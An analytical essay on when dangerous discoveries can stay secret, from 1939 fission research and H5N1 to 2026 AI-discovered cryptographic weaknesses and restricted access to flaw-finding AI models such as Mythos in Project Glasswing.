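The students showed that people with their skills could copy GPT-2. Many would-be propagandists had less skill, and withholding the model might have kept it from them if the students had not published. Kerckhoffs's principle is advice for people who can redesign the system they are protecting. The makers of the hospital software should repair the flaw instead of hoping that nobody notices it, but that does not mean the laboratory should publish it before the repair is finished. With a dangerous virus, there may be nothing to redesign and no key to change.

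### How long secrets last

The rediscovery rate is the chance, over some period, that someone else independently finds what a person is withholding. If the rate r stays constant, the share of a set of secrets still unknown to others after t periods is (1 − r)^t, and half are gone after

t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r).

| Rediscovery rate | Half are gone after | Still secret after three months | Still secret after two years |
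|---|---|---|---|
| **6% a year** | 11 years | 98% | 88% |
| **20% a year** | 3 years | 95% | 64% |
| **10% a month** | 7 months | 73% | 8% |

A secret that has to last three months is fairly safe at either of the yearly rates, but at 10% a month, more than a quarter of such secrets fail.

The 6% figure comes from Ablon and Bogart's study for RAND, which used the records of a private group that built more than 200 attack programs between 2002 and 2016. The programs exploited flaws that the software makers did not know about. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, and 0.87% in a typical 90-day period.

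But the same study also implies a faster rate of about 13% a year, because half of the 127 attack programs whose history was clear enough survived for no more than 5.07 years. Part of the difference is probably because 5.76% is the median of the yearly rates, so a few bad years hardly affect it. The 5.76% figure also counts programs as undiscovered if their status was uncertain or if their flaws had disappeared when someone rewrote the software. Someone planning to keep a flaw secret should probably assume a half-life of five years rather than 11.

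*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated serious, reported to the makers of four software products. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall. By product, it was 3.5% for OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library), 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

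The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. The RAND group had chosen flaws for use in attacks, and may have looked in places that other people ignored. The flaws studied by Herr and colleagues were in popular products that many people were searching, often for a reward. The rediscovery rate also varied with severity. In figures from Bugcrowd, a company that organises such searches, it was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and kept quiet, so both probably underestimate the rate that matters most to a defender.

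#### Easy and hard secrets

Assuming a constant rate of rediscovery can be misleading. Of the Android flaws, 13.9% were reported a second time within a month and 20.2% within three months, but only 21.9% within a year. If the first month's rate had continued, the one-year figure would have passed 80%. Part of the levelling off comes from the method, since people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public. The rest is probably because some flaws are much easier to find than others.

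For example, suppose 20 of 100 secrets are easy, with a 50% chance of rediscovery each month, and the other 80 are hard, with a 0.5% chance. About 10 secrets are rediscovered in the first month. If that rate continued, half of the secrets would be gone in a little over six months, but it actually takes almost eight years. A secret that has survived for six months is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and is likely to last much longer unless searchers get better tools.

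### Rediscovery since AI began finding flaws

AI may make it easy to find information that was once hard to discover. In January 2026, OpenSSL's maintainers announced 12 new flaws, and *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* reports that a single company's AI system had found them all. OpenSSL had the lowest rediscovery rate in 2017, but that rate depended on few people being able and willing to search its code.

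Most of the evidence about rediscovery by AI comes from people who maintain software. On the mailing list, Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws while they were still supposed to be secret. Greg KH (2026) wrote that Linux kernel developers were getting duplicate reports within a few days. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs had been reported more than once.

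Bagnall did not say how long the duplicates took to arrive. If a third of flaws have a second finder within three months, others will have found half of a set of secret flaws after about five months. If a third have a second finder within a year, that will take about 20 months. Bagnall's report is one developer's impression of one project, and ROI AI (2026), a security vendor, replied in the same discussion that it had seen little evidence of duplicates. Still, reports from three separate projects make it hard to rely on a rate of 6% a year for flaws that publicly available AI can find.

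*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested rediscovery by giving ten small or inexpensive models the files containing real flaws that AI had already found. Together the models could rediscover most of the flaws, but no single run could. Repeating the search helped, and so did switching models, because different models missed different flaws. An attacker can therefore make up for a weak model by using it more often.

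*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) had less success with six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. GPT-5.5 found two of them, plus another Mythos-linked flaw while looking for a different one. Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. Flaws found by the most advanced models may therefore stay secret longer, at least until other models catch up. In both experiments, the models were told which file to search, which is easier than searching a whole program. Someone who has read a revealing announcement may have a similar advantage.

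A second discovery does not always lead to harm. The duplicates that maintainers see come from people honest enough to report them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, about the same proportion as for other flaws. The figure covers the first half of 2026 and counts only confirmed attacks, so the true number could be higher.

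Some participants in the mailing-list discussion wanted to treat any flaw that AI finds as already public and give up on secrecy. Bagnall pointed out that AI also makes it easier to build an attack from a fix or an announcement, so it is more important for everyone to install fixes at the same time. A few days of secrecy may be enough to coordinate that, even when a few months is unrealistic. The problem also extends beyond software flaws, since two AI laboratories made cryptographic discoveries independently of each other in 2026.

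### The unilateralist's curse

Every rediscovery adds another person who might decide to publish. When any member of a group can act alone, whoever is most optimistic about the results in practice makes the decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) analyses this danger. In one of its examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

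Suppose ten well-meaning people hold a secret that would do harm if released, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to release. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one of them releases it. With 20 holders, that chance is 88%. To keep the chance of release to 10% with ten holders, each would need an error rate of about 1%. The danger is smaller if the holders tend to make the same mistakes. If they all rely on the same report, and either all misjudge the secret or none do, the chance of release is 10%.

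Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested three remedies. One is for the holders to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which works well if they know who the others are and can talk safely. Another, for holders who cannot talk, is to take account of the unilateralist's curse in their own reasoning. Suppose a release is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each holder judges correctly 90% of the time. A holder who thinks it is safe has a 90% chance of being right. Learning that one equally reliable colleague disagrees lowers this to 50%, and a second dissenter lowers it to 10%. If several others have had the secret for months without publishing it, their silence may be evidence that they disagree.

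The remaining remedy is to defer to the group, such as by accepting a majority vote even when one is sure that the majority is wrong. If release required six of the ten votes and members made errors independently, a harmful release would happen only about once in 7,000 cases. The rate is probably higher in real committees because members influence each other. A vote also cannot bind someone outside the group who rediscovers the secret.

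The reverse problem arises when each holder has a veto. If disclosure would be useful and each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. People can reconsider a blocked disclosure later, which they cannot do with a published secret, but users remain exposed in the meantime. A software maker may also block disclosure to avoid the expense or embarrassment of admitting a flaw.

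Security researchers limit this veto with a deadline, usually giving the maker up to 90 days to release a fix before they go public. According to The Decoder, the security expert Himanshu Anand thinks AI has undermined this practice, partly because the practice assumes the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw. At a rediscovery rate of 10% a month, someone else would find 27% of flaws before a 90-day deadline. That is a reason for a shorter deadline, but maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle might then have to publish flaws before they have had time to fix them.

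## Withholding discoveries, from nuclear fission to cryptography

People have often tried to keep dangerous discoveries secret, and the secrets have lasted anywhere from days to decades. Nobody can test what earlier publication would have done, but it is often possible to find out who else made the discovery, how soon, and whether the people who kept it secret did anything useful in the meantime.

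### The chain reaction

In 1939, before any government had asked them to, a group of physicists tried to stop their colleagues from publishing on nuclear fission. The historian Spencer Weart describes the attempt in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), as does Alex Wellerstein in *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, published chemical evidence of fission in January 1939. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others, which would make a chain reaction possible, and perhaps a bomb. On February 2, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest keeping results on this question out of the journals.

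Groups in Paris and New York detected the neutrons released by fission within weeks of each other. Joliot-Curie's group published in March. The New York physicists asked a journal to hold their own papers, and a colleague cabled Paris asking the French to withhold their next results. The French refused, partly because news of related American work had already appeared, and the New York papers then came out too. On April 22 the French reported that each split atom released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is nearer 2.5). Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about uranium.

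A single refusal ended the attempt. But the French had a point, since several groups could make the measurement, including some in Germany. Silence might have delayed the German letters by a few months, but probably not by years.

A new attempt to withhold research in 1940 worked much better. Two physicists in California had published evidence for element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. That summer American journals began sending papers on uranium to a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit, which advised them on what to hold back. Authors could still get credit, because the journals recorded when each paper had arrived and printed it after the war. In 1940 much of Europe was already at war, and fewer groups were free to publish the same results.

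The withheld discovery most likely to have mattered was Enrico Fermi's finding in New York that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite and got a discouraging result, probably because of impurities, and the German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's paper might have corrected the mistake. However, at least one German physicist had suspected impurities, and the army thought sufficiently pure graphite would be too expensive. The German project was also short of money and priority, so secrecy may have helped without being decisive.

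Secrecy about American nuclear research helped reveal to the Soviet Union that a bomb project existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies later supplied many of the details. The Soviet Union still took until 1949 to test a bomb because it also needed uranium, plutonium and large factories.

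### Wartime patents

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, mostly in war-related fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order halted the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or seek a patent abroad. The office lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so even the longest of those lasted only about five years.

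In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross compared inventions under the programme's secrecy orders with similar ones that had none. The orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view. They also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it, and made it harder for firms to sell products based on it. Some of the harm therefore comes after the secrecy ends, because an inventor who first reads about a device in 1946 instead of 1942 starts improving it four years late, which delays everyone who would have built on those improvements.

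Officials did not choose the inventions at random, which complicates the comparison. If they picked the most important ones, other inventors would normally have built on these more than on the rest, so the comparison understates the harm from secrecy. If they picked devices that were useful only in war, interest would have fallen in 1945 anyway, so the comparison overstates the harm.

The benefit is harder to measure than the harm, because nobody knows what Germany or Japan would have done with the designs. Inventors who wanted a patent risked losing it if they talked, which gave the programme one advantage that physicists in 1939 lacked.

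### Bird flu in ferrets

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

That December, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The idea was to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody had a workable way of deciding who qualified. By then, Fouchier had described the work at a conference, and reviewers had read the manuscripts.

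In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to about a year. The board looked at revised papers in March and changed its mind, backing publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Supporters of publication argued that the details could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after the board first objected.

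No one is known to have misused the papers, but this is weak evidence that publishing was safe. If the chance of misuse were 1% a year, 14 years without an incident would still be 87% likely, and a 1% yearly chance of starting a pandemic would be far too high. The delay gave governments time to write new rules for risky research, and the pause kept laboratories from doing more of these experiments for a while, but neither produced a defence against the altered viruses.

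### The dispute over public cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data private and proving who sent it, differs from bird flu research because the agency that protects a government's messages may also want to read other people's. The US National Security Agency (NSA) does both jobs, so it can benefit from a secret weakness even if that weakness is bad for the public.

In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a form of public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept it secret. Three academics in the United States, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it as RSA. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997, though keeping it secret had been of little use since RSA was published.

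Academic work like this alarmed the NSA. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that members who discussed cryptography at international meetings might break arms-export law. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, turned to persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

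Voluntary review did not stop the field from growing. Researchers could ignore it, and those in other countries had little reason to take part. If the NSA had succeeded, it could perhaps have read more foreign messages, but shops and banks would probably have had worse protection when customers began sending card numbers over the internet.

A secret in cryptography lasted much longer, about 16 years. In 1974, the IBM designers of a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed the cipher to resist it. They kept the attack secret after discussions with the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. IBM's users were protected throughout, but designers who didn't know about the attack kept producing ciphers that it could break.

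### The attacks that Anthropic published

By 2026, AI could do some of this work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, described two new attacks found by Mythos Preview.

One attack was on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or program comes from the right sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Experts had examined HAWK for two years before Mythos found the attack, which took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but would need keys twice as long to regain the security their designers had claimed.

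The other attack was on AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's stored and transmitted data. It works only on a weakened form with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Mythos made the best previous attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice.

Anthropic withheld the results briefly. It told HAWK's designers about them in June and gave advance copies to the US government and companies. It then published both papers in full, along with code for the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

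Publishing was an easy decision. Nobody was using HAWK or seven-round AES, so attackers gained almost nothing, while the US standards agency, NIST, could stop considering a weak candidate before anyone depended on it. The HAWK attack would also have been difficult to keep secret for long. Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, noted that it applied well-known mathematical tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Someone else with a good model and $100,000 might well have found it.

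The work on AES suggests that news that an attack exists could also help someone else's AI model find it. At first, Claude gave up because it thought nobody could improve on the known attacks, and an Anthropic researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new.

Anthropic ended its account by asking what researchers should do if a model broke something that people actually used.

### Two weeks of rumours

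By November, Anthropic had another set of results, this time about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. The main result was a method that lets a quantum computer solve some of these problems faster, but only when the keys are far larger than any in use.

Anthropic shared the work with outside cryptographers on November 16, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* reported that it also disclosed the findings at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By November 26 *Nature* was asking whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and by that weekend there were rumours that RSA had been broken, though nothing in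 the papers broke it.

On November 29 the technology entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a code computed from a text, and posting one lets people prove later that they knew the text. But anyone who guesses the text can confirm the guess by computing its hash. Someone had recovered the title by the next morning, according to the timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Anthropic published that evening.

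A new group of more than 20 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards. The group advised organisations to keep moving to those standards and, where possible, to use hybrids, which combine two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Stopping the move would have been a mistake, because a far smaller quantum computer is enough to break the older methods.

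Some mathematicians were angry that Anthropic had kept a harmless result secret. Elliot Glazer, quoted by Mowshowitz, called the secrecy shameful and blamed it for the panic. But outsiders needed time to confirm that the result was harmless, and two weeks is not long. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) placed more of the blame on people who speculated instead of waiting for the disclosure. A short public notice on November 16, stating that a theoretical result was under review and that nobody should stop upgrading, might have prevented much of the alarm, but it would also have started the speculation ten days sooner.

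### Weaknesses in methods already in use

The harder case that Anthropic had raised in July was also happening. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had each found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Both told the US government.

The public heard of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA (2026) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some systems in current use. It advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a joint statement reported by WPXI, the NSA and two other US agencies said that recent AI advances did not present an immediate and widespread threat. Nine technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the advice the same day. In London, Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that the discovery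 was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had found the weaknesses separately, and that these lie in the underlying mathematics, not in faulty software. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

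The companies disclosed that weaknesses exist but withheld everything an attacker would need to use them. The public warning told other laboratories that a search could succeed, but it also gave organisations a reason to replace working equipment, which they rarely do without one. Gongora, in *Digital security*, writes that organisations he has worked with accept that they must upgrade their encryption, but then ask whether it could wait a few more years.

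Clues about the target came out almost at once. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed, and when someone online asked what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." Elliptic curve cryptography is the other main kind of public-key encryption in use. The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, a popular elliptic curve. These clues don't show how an attack works, and people already expected to replace both methods because of quantum computers. Still, replacing a weak method on millions of machines inevitably draws attention to it.

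Outsiders also have to take the seriousness of the December weaknesses on trust, although they could run the HAWK attack themselves. The NSA's two jobs make that trust harder. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) had warned in September that intelligence agencies tend to keep such discoveries to themselves, and that a laboratory might be sworn to secrecy. It is reassuring that the NSA told people to stop relying on the weak methods, since it would have done the opposite if it mainly wanted to exploit them, but it may not have told the public everything.

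### Whether the secret can last long enough

The time needed depends on how quickly people can replace the weak methods. NIST has estimated that replacing an algorithm takes 10 to 20 years. The move to post-quantum methods began well before December, so part of that time has passed. About 70% of internet traffic in Britain already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse.

WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* and Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* report some of the dates below. AFCEA, an association for military communications, says the 2026 US order applies to critical federal systems.

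| Who | What they plan to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| **US national security agencies** | Buy only quantum-resistant new systems | From January 1, 2027 |
| **Cloudflare** | Finish most critical systems | End of March 2027 |
| **OpenAI and Anthropic** | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| **US government** | Move critical federal systems | End of 2030, previously 2035 |
| **Britain** | Move the highest-priority services | 2031 |
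| **Britain** | Finish the whole move | 2035 |

NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that an attacker independently finds the weaknesses. The secret then has an 87% chance of lasting the seven months until OpenAI and Anthropic have moved, but only a 38% chance of lasting the four years until critical federal systems have moved. At 5% a month, the chances are 70% and 9%. Nobody outside the companies can say which rate is closer to the truth. Two companies found the weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests a high rate, but both had unusually strong models, and because the dates are withheld, nobody else can work out how far apart the discoveries were.

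Replacing a weak cryptographic method before attackers can exploit it gives only partial protection. A signature method is safe to abandon once everyone has stopped accepting its signatures, but spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have a way to break the encryption. The NSA warned that adversaries are already copying messages for this purpose. An upgrade in 2027 does not protect a diplomat's message copied in 2025, so keeping the weakness secret still matters for as long as the message is sensitive.

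Some equipment is also hard to upgrade. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA told operators to list where they use vulnerable methods and to prioritize hardware that checks signatures on its own firmware, since they may be unable to change the checking method after purchase. A factory controller bought in 2026 with a vulnerable method could remain vulnerable until someone replaces it.

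### The request to pause research

The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* described a narrower request, under which small teams could continue if they coordinated closely with the agency. The companies' joint statement of December 5 did not announce a pause, and they appear to be continuing the research.

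They quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a threat and respond. But disclosing discoveries carefully is different from slowing them. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies have an interest in continuing their own research, but neither fact makes the argument wrong.

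Public-key encryption supports Goldwasser's argument, since GCHQ's secrecy did not prevent others from finding it within four years. The argument is weaker if the pause is short, because four years, or even four months, could help defenders who are already replacing a system. A pause would also leave fewer secrets to steal from the companies.

It probably makes sense to treat attacks on old and new methods differently. Research on post-quantum methods should continue, because people are about to depend on them and need to know of any flaw first. HAWK is a good example. For RSA and elliptic curves, the decision to replace them has already been made, so an even better attack would tell defenders little except to hurry, while giving thieves something more valuable to take. Limiting that work to a few people, as the NSA reportedly suggested, seems reasonable. (One exception would be research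 into how soon others could find the same attack, since this would help governments to set deadlines.)

### Comparing the cases

In the table, "good" means a condition helped the secret protect people, or would have helped if the secret had lasted. The ratings are rough judgments, and adding them up would be misleading because one bad condition can ruin a secret. In 1939, for example, the difficulty of building a bomb gave the world more time than the physicists' silence did.

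| Case | Rediscovery | Number of holders | Further obstacles | Use of the time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fission, 1939** | Poor: two groups within weeks | Poor: one group refused | Good: a bomb took years of industrial work | None: the attempt failed |
| **Fission, 1940–45** | Mixed: few rivals, but capable ones | Mixed: spies got in as the project grew | Good: the same | Good for the Allies, who built a bomb first |
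| **Wartime patents** | Unknown | Good: few people knew each secret | Mixed: it depended on the invention | Mixed: later invention suffered |
| **NSA review of papers** | Poor: researchers worked in many countries | Poor: authors could ignore it | Poor: others could use published mathematics | Poor: it gained little time |
| **H5N1** | Poor: two laboratories in the same year | Poor: reviewers and a conference audience knew | Good: the work needs skilled virologists | Mixed: new rules, but no new defence |
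| **HAWK and AES** | Poor for HAWK, unclear for AES | Mixed: designers, officials and companies knew | Good: nobody used the broken versions | Good: HAWK's designers withdrew it |
| **Lattice papers** | Unknown | Poor: rumours within ten days | Good: it needs an enormous quantum computer | Good: outsiders checked the result |
| **Weaknesses withheld in December 2026** | Poor: two companies found them | Mixed: governments and some companies know | Unknown | Mixed: some will move in 2027, others years later |

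## Restricting access to AI models

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it, so a developer whose model is good at finding flaws has a reason to let defenders use the model first. Defenders can then start fixing flaws before attackers get an equally capable model.

### From internal use to open weights

Developers can give people different degrees of access to a model, and some of these are easier to reverse than others.

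| Access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal use** | The developer's staff | Almost everything, including whether to keep the model | Harm the model does during development |
| **Vetted partners** | Chosen organisations | Who belongs to the programme | What partners have learned or leaked |
| **Filtered public access** | Anyone with an account, except for requests that filters block | The filters, the accounts and whether the service continues | Answers that users have saved |
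| **Open weights** | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Only later versions | The model itself |

A developer can also combine these, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners, and as OpenAI did with Astra.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to their own tasks and rely on them not to change. Some safety research is also impossible without open weights. But a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. A developer in doubt should therefore start with narrow access.

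In 2019, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for spam and fake news, so it released four versions, from smallest to largest, in February, May, August and November. By the time OpenAI released the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, two Brown University students had already published a copy of similar size.

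In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. Fears of misuse were probably unfounded, at least for a model that weak, but nine months without known misuse is little evidence of what a much better model would do. Delaying the full model's release still gave researchers time to build detectors and study how persuasive its text was.

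### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview was a harder test of restricted access because it was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, and did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

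Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations to the project in June. They are in more than 15 countries and include suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws (rated high or critical), according to Anthropic's May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

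Epoch AI found that recorded flaws at 21 organisations had risen to 262% above the 2025 level by May, which supports the same conclusion. The true rise may be larger, because flaws are often recorded some time after they are discovered.

But extra spending may explain part of that rise, and some of the money came from OpenAI's Daybreak. Mozilla's comparison has the same problem, since the two searches may have differed in effort as well as model. A fair test would run both models on the same code with the same budget.

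The partners also needed skilled people. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that such models worked best alongside experienced researchers who could separate usable flaws from noise. A small organisation with access to Mythos but no security staff would have benefited much less from it.

### Found but not fixed

Finding flaws protects people only after maintainers fix them and users install the fixes. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

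In November the security firm VulnCheck published a harsh assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It was based on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings from the company's open-source work. Only 217 findings were marked "fixed". Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so about 4% were fixed.

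Anthropic's dashboard (2026), however, lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or about 12%. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, traced the difference to definitions. The higher figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. It is probably the better estimate, although it doesn't show how many users have installed the fixes.

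Two of VulnCheck's other criticisms are also weaker than they look. It wrote that Anthropic had recorded only 15 new fixes since September. But the dashboard's count was 421 when VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity examined it for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so it had risen by 208. VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another Anthropic finding. Garrity had better evidence of rediscovery in September, when 18 of the flaws revealed by then turned out to have been patched before Anthropic reported them.

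The complaint about overworked maintainers is justified. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious. In October, Anthropic introduced a scanner that sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them. The maintainer of curl looked at 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real but minor ones. The other nine were still waiting for a decision.

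More than half of the reports had gone out since late summer, so many more fixes may follow. The ledger also omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. Companies can usually make such repairs faster than volunteers. Anthropic's paying customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

As of November, attackers had used two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. That number alone doesn't show whether the fixes came in time or attackers had little use for most of the flaws.

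### What other models reproduced

Two security companies, both of which sell competing tools, tested whether ordinary models could already find the same flaws as Mythos Preview. If ordinary models could, restricting Mythos Preview would have protected people less than Anthropic claimed.

The first, AISLE, gave small, cheap models the piece of code containing a flaw that Mythos had found in FreeBSD, an operating system. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models spotted it. Only one of them fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

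Critics replied that AISLE had made the task too easy. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objected that AISLE had shown the models which code to examine and given them hints about what to look for. Another critic gave a model the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models on the repaired code three times each. Only one model was right every time, and three were wrong every time.

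Those errors matter because a real search covers a lot of harmless code. The core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files, so a model that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would produce 350 false reports.

AISLE's next experiment, for Fort's *System Over Model*, was better. AISLE built a simple scanner that examines every file and then checks its own findings. Given the whole 1,653-line file, five of six models found the FreeBSD flaw in at least two of three runs, and five of the six never reported it in the repaired version. AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD core with one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. Researchers reviewed the top 30 to 40 and found several real bugs, including a memory-handling bug about 26 years old. All of AISLE's experiments cost less than $100 in total. But the scanner reliably found only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE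 had already found in OpenSSL.

The second company, Vidoc Security, reports in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* that it tested two stronger public models on five of Anthropic's published examples. The models received the right file and divided it into sections themselves.

| Software with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **FreeBSD** | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
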